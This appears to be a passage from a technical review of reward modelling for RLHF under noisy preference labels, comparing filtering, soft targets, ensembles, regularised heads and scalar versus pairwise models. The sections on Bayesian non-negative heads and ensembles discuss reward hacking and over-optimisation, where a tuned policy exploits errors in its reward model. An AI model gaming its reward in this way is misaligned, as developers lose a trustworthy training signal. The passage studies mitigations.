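*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* compares using a larger model with using a method for handling noisy labels. The researchers flipped some of the training labels in PKU-SafeRLHF and tested on unaltered labels. With ordinary training, replacing a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a 72-billion-parameter one cut the mean squared error from 0.087 to 0.078. Their method, SelectiveRM, cut it to 0.066 with the smaller model. SelectiveRM matches each label with the model's predictions for responses of similar meaning and ignores the share of labels that match worst. The paper's main experiments train only a small network on frozen embeddings. If the size comparison did the same, it may understate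 the gain from fully training the larger model.

### Repeated labels and soft targets

Repeated labels are worth paying for in the test set, where they help estimate the highest accuracy that label noise allows and give a fairer score. In the training set, the money is usually better spent on new pairs. As a rule of thumb, a label that is wrong with probability $e$ carries about $(1-2e)^2$ as much information as a correct one. If a quarter of labels are wrong at random, the majority of three votes is still wrong on 16% of pairs, so it carries about as much information as 0.47 correct labels. Three different pairs with one label each carry about as much as 0.75 correct labels in total. This comparison assumes that annotators err independently and that new responses cost little.

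Soft targets keep margins from growing without limit, but they don't identify the wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues compared them with ordinary training on five combinations of training and test data. With the original labels, average accuracy was 72.6% for both methods. Soft targets raised it from 67.8% to 69.9% when 20% of the training labels were flipped, but lowered it from 62.8% to 61.9% when 40% were flipped. The comparison did not include iterative data smoothing, which adjusts each target using the model's own predictions.

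### Collaborative reward modelling step by step

Filtering goes further and leaves suspicious pairs out of training. The simplest filter drops the pairs on which the model has the highest loss, but this tends to keep pairs that agree with the model's existing mistakes. Zhang and colleagues' collaborative reward modelling uses two reward models, each of which selects training pairs for the other.

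At the start of each epoch, one of the two models scores all the training pairs, and the method sorts them by reward margin, from largest to smallest. Both models then train on the pairs in that order, starting with the easy ones. In each batch, each model computes its Bradley-Terry loss on every pair and passes the 70% or 80% with the lowest loss to the other model, which updates only on those. When training ends, the developer keeps only the model that does better on a held-out set, so running it takes no more compute than running an ordinary reward model.

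The table shows accuracy after Zhang and colleagues flipped 40% of the training labels. The test labels were unaltered.

| Training set | Held-out pairs, ordinary | Held-out pairs, collaborative | RewardBench, ordinary | RewardBench, collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.0% | 61.1% | 64.4% | 74.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 62.6% | 64.1% | 66.5% | 72.1% |
| Skywork-Reward | – | – | 60.6% | 69.4% |

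The gains are large on RewardBench but small on held-out pairs from the training source. Noise in the test labels explains part of this for HH-RLHF. If a quarter of those labels are wrong at random, a gain of 1.1 points in observed accuracy corresponds to about 2.3 points against the true preferences. UltraFeedback's labels are probably much cleaner, yet the gain there was also small, possibly because the filter drops any pair that conflicts with the general pattern, including correctly labelled pairs that reflect something specific to the source. Dropping these could help on a general benchmark but not on the source's own test set.

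The method also does more than remove wrong labels. A single model trained on the sorted HH-RLHF pairs without a filter scored 71.5% on RewardBench, achieving 7.1 points of the full method's 9.9-point gain. Exchanging pairs without sorting them gave 72.3%. A single model that filtered by its own loss reached only 67.6%. With no flipped labels, the full method raised the score from 66.5% to 77.6%, a slightly larger gain than with 40% of labels flipped.

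Exchanging pairs without sorting closely resembles co-teaching, a method from 2018. In the optimal-transport experiments, co-teaching reduced the error on PKU-SafeRLHF only from 0.089 to 0.082, while SelectiveRM reduced it to 0.057. Those experiments scored single responses, so they don't contradict Zhang and colleagues' results, but they suggest the benefit of exchanging pairs depends on the setting.

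Filtering requires an estimate of how many labels are wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest having experts or a stronger language model relabel a random 5% of the dataset. The estimate matters most when noise is heavy. With 40% of the labels flipped, dropping 30% of each batch gave 74.4% on RewardBench, but dropping either 10% or 40% gave 69.8%. Any filter that drops high-loss pairs will keep errors that a model can learn to predict, because those pairs have a low loss.

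### Command A's two-stage recipe

The simplest remedy for memorisation is to show the model each pair only once. *Command A* reports that performance collapsed on a second epoch, so its recipe is built around a single pass over the data. The reward model first trains for one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality pairs, which an ensemble of reward models has relabelled. It then trains on about 350,000 high-quality pairs, with a peak learning rate about a thirteenth as high.

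The labels in the second stage were probabilities. Some came from the strength of the human preference and others from ensembles of models. If a model's label contradicted the human annotation, the pair went into the first stage instead. The most reliable pairs got a label of 0.999, and reliable ties got 0.5.

These labels determine how large training can make the margins. The best margin is $\ln 999$, or about 6.9, for a label of 0.999, and 1.4 for a label of 0.8. A tie has a best margin of zero, so it teaches the model that a difference between two responses doesn't matter, such as whether the same advice about rice is written as a list or a sentence. An ordinary dataset of winners and losers has no direct examples of such differences.

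The finished model scored 92.7% on RewardBench. The report's section on reward models doesn't compare it with a model trained in a single stage or on ordinary labels, so the score doesn't show which part of the training method helped. Relabelling by an ensemble can correct an isolated mistake, but if all the models favour long answers, the new labels will too.

### Regularising the hidden representation

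Another approach restricts what the network can use to compute the reward. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, replace the usual linear head with a sum over factors that can't be negative:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k \theta_k(x,y)\,\Phi_k, \qquad \theta_k \ge 0,\ \Phi_k \ge 0$$

The network estimates a probability distribution for each factor $\theta_k$ of a response, and all responses share the weights $\Phi_k$. A penalty pulls the distributions of both the factors and the weights towards fixed priors that favour values near zero for most factors. This is meant to make each reward depend on a few factors and to remove accidental ones, such as length.

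The restriction comes mainly from the penalty. Requiring positive numbers rules out very little, because only differences between rewards matter. The penalty grows roughly in proportion to the factors, while the benefit of widening an already large margin shrinks exponentially, so the best margin for a pair with a single label is now finite. Duan and colleagues report less over-optimisation and better results under distribution shift.

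*VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar penalty but separates the importance of each objective, such as safety or helpfulness, from the features of the response. To support the method, the paper bounds the error on new pairs by the training error plus a complexity term. With many pairs, that term approaches $\sqrt{k/2}$, where $k$ is the average penalty per pair in nats. More data doesn't make the term disappear, because the total penalty grows with the number of pairs. At an average penalty of 0.5 nats, the bound adds 50 percentage points to the training error, so it can't guarantee that the model does better than guessing. The method may still work well, but the bound isn't strong evidence that it does.

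In the weak-to-strong experiments described earlier, a simpler penalty on changes to the representations helped only a little on unfamiliar datasets. None of these penalties would help a model that ranks its training pairs poorly.

### Ensembles

Models trained on the same pairs with different random seeds tend to agree on general patterns but not always on rare or noisy pairs. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five small reward models this way and combined their scores in three ways. The first takes the average, the second takes the lowest score, and the third subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average:

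$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{unc}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\text{Var}_i(R_i)$$

Coste and colleagues used ensembles of reward models to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses per prompt, and treated the scores of a seven-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles improved the true reward of the chosen response by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

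With noisy labels, averaging the five models' scores still led to over-optimisation, in which stronger selection eventually lowers the true reward. One model that greatly overrates a response can raise the average enough for that response to win. Under the worst-case rule, a bad response wins only if all five models overrate it. Neither the worst-case rule nor the third rule showed over-optimisation in best-of-N sampling. In reinforcement learning, both needed a small penalty, weighted at 0.01, for drifting from the reference model. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

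These gains would be hard to predict from accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, an ensemble of two separately trained models scored 68.8% on RewardBench, only 2.3 points more than a single model.

A developer can also use disagreement within an ensemble to help decide which pairs to label next. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, trained five preference models on separate parts of UltraFeedback, which a language model had relabelled. The ensemble was correct on 92.0% of the tenth of new pairs where the models disagreed least, and on 59.4% of the tenth where they disagreed most.

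Formenti and colleagues then trained one language model to write responses that cause disagreement and another to write responses that resist it. The ensemble misranked 29.7% of the resulting high-disagreement pairs, compared with 34.3% of ordinary pairs from the untrained models and about 44% of those with high disagreement. The trained models produced more high-disagreement pairs per response, but a developer with a fixed labelling budget would have found more errors by labelling high-disagreement pairs from the untrained models.

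### Explicit, implicit and reasoning reward models

An explicit reward model requires an extra training run, but it then takes less compute to use than an implicit reward. It processes each response once, while an implicit reward requires probabilities from both the tuned model and the reference model.

The extra run helps most when preference pairs are scarce or the model will have to score unfamiliar wording. Razin and colleagues found a much larger advantage for explicit models with 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs than Lin and colleagues did with about 100,000 pairs. An explicit model is also the safer choice if its scores will guide further training, since it produced the better language model in the iterative DPO experiment.

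If a developer already has a model tuned with DPO on many pairs, its implicit reward may be good enough to score more pairs from the same source. The evidence conflicts for maths and code, so a developer should test both implicit and explicit reward models on a few hundred pairs from the new domain.

Generative reward models that reason before scoring are well suited to pairs that have a clear winner but take several steps to judge. Such a model could check each claim in the answer that recommends leaving rice on the counter, then lower the answer's score for the unsafe claim. Reasoning can't help on pairs where opinion is evenly split, because there is nothing more to find out.

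Razin and colleagues' generative model, which wrote no reasoning, was less accurate than the explicit model on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. If reasoning models do better, the cause must therefore be the written reasoning rather than the generative format. The criteria-based judge in *CDRRM* (2026) needed few examples, which is some indication that written reasoning can replace preference data.

A direct test would be to train an explicit head and a reasoning model on the same pairs, then compare them on pairs where all annotators agreed. Any gain from the reasoning model would have to justify the extra compute, because it may write hundreds of tokens for each score. Choosing the best of 100 responses would mean generating that much text 100 times.

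### Scalar rewards and pairwise preference models

The models discussed so far mostly score each response separately. A pairwise preference model instead reads two responses together and predicts which one people will prefer. This lets it represent cyclic preferences, which is impossible with a single score per response. In a 2026 appendix, Formenti and colleagues argue that this flexibility can make preferences harder to learn from limited data.

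They consider $K$ responses to one prompt, with $n$ labels for every pair. They assume that each response has a true reward $r_i$ and that people prefer response $i$ to response $j$ with probability

$$P_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2} + r_i - r_j$$

This is a simpler formula than Bradley-Terry, but it also depends only on the difference in reward. An unrestricted pairwise model estimates each probability from that pair's $n$ labels alone. A scalar model estimates a response's reward from its results against all the others:

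$$\hat r_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j\ne i}\Big(\bar Y_{ij} - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)$$

Here $\bar Y_{ij}$ is the share of labels that favour response $i$ over response $j$. Each estimated reward thus pools information from $K-1$ comparisons.

Formenti and colleagues derive an upper bound on each method's largest error, and the pairwise model's bound is larger by a factor of order $\sqrt{K}$. Upper bounds alone don't prove that the actual errors differ, but comparing the variances does. If opinion is close to even on every pair and a pair's own vote share has variance $v$, the difference between two pooled rewards has variance $2v/K$. With $K = 20$ responses, the scalar model's standard error is about a third of the pairwise model's.

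The scalar model's advantage over the pairwise model depends on the true preferences fitting a scalar reward. Suppose three answers form a cycle in which each beats the next 70% of the time. Fitted to all three pairs, the scalar model gives every answer the same reward and predicts 50% for each pair, however many labels it receives. The pairwise model's predictions approach 70% as labels accumulate.

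The argument also compares a scalar reward with a pairwise model that learns every pair separately. A neural network that reads two responses shares features across pairs, so it pools information too, and its disadvantage relative to a scalar reward may be much smaller. In most preference datasets, each response appears in only one comparison, so a scalar reward can also pool information only through shared features. A scalar reward is still the simpler choice when data is scarce and there are few signs of cyclic preferences.

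### How much accuracy matters for the tuned model

Accuracy counts all test pairs equally, but tuning a policy against a reward model pushes it toward the responses with the highest scores. Suppose a reward model ranks 100 answers perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first. It still ranks 98% of all pairs correctly. Choosing the highest-scoring of four random answers selects that worst answer only 4% of the time, but choosing the highest-scoring of all 100 selects it every time. A less accurate model whose errors fall in the middle of the ranking would be safer.

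The TLDR experiment on smoothing and Malik and colleagues' finding on model lineage showed that accuracy is an incomplete guide. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with the original HH-RLHF labels, soft targets raised an explicit reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 66.5% to 69.8%, but a language model tuned by DPO with soft targets seems to have done worse than one tuned by ordinary DPO. On Arena-Hard, the collaborative method's language model won 58% and lost 12% of comparisons with the soft-target DPO model, and won 34% and lost 28% with the ordinary DPO model. This evidence is indirect, because the explicit reward model wasn't used to train either DPO model.

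Reward margins matter as well as accuracy. Suppose two reward models both prefer the safe answer about rice, one by 0.2 and the other by 2, and the reference model writes the safe and unsafe answers equally often. If the penalty for drifting from the reference model has a weight of 0.5, the best policy writes the safe answer 60% of the time under the first reward model and 98% under the second, even though both models have the same accuracy on this pair. Lowering the penalty can correct a reward scale that is too small everywhere, but not margins that are too small on some pairs and too large on others.

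The earlier proof by Razin and other colleagues showed that small differences between rewards also slow reinforcement learning, because the policy learns from differences between the scores of its sampled responses. A developer should therefore check both how often a reward model ranks test pairs correctly and how much its scores differ across responses from the policy it will train.

### What limited preference data can support

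Aouad and colleagues calculated how much true reward a policy can gain from a limited number of comparisons. If the true rewards of responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain over the reference policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $K$ is now the divergence from the reference policy in nats. $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. It roughly measures how much comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference policy can't raise this limit and increases the risk of over-optimisation.

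The table uses an invented value of 0.01 for $p$. The third column shows how many responses best-of-N sampling would need to reach that divergence.

| Comparisons | Largest useful divergence (nats) | Equivalent best-of-N | Maximum gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.7 | 110 | 2.7σ |
| 20,000 | 6.0 | 1,100 | 3.5σ |
| 200,000 | 8.3 | 11,000 | 4.1σ |

Training a reward model on ten times as many comparisons lets a developer choose from about ten times as many responses, but the last tenfold increase raises the maximum gain by only 18%. A developer with few comparisons should therefore limit how far the policy moves, for instance by stopping reinforcement learning earlier.

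Label noise can lower the gain a policy actually achieves, but the gain still grew with $M$ in roughly the predicted way even when about a third of the labels differed from the clean ones. A plain logarithm of $M$ fitted almost as well, so the data don't firmly establish the square root. Aouad and colleagues tested the law by selecting and reweighting responses from a fixed language model, with another reward model as the judge. They leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.
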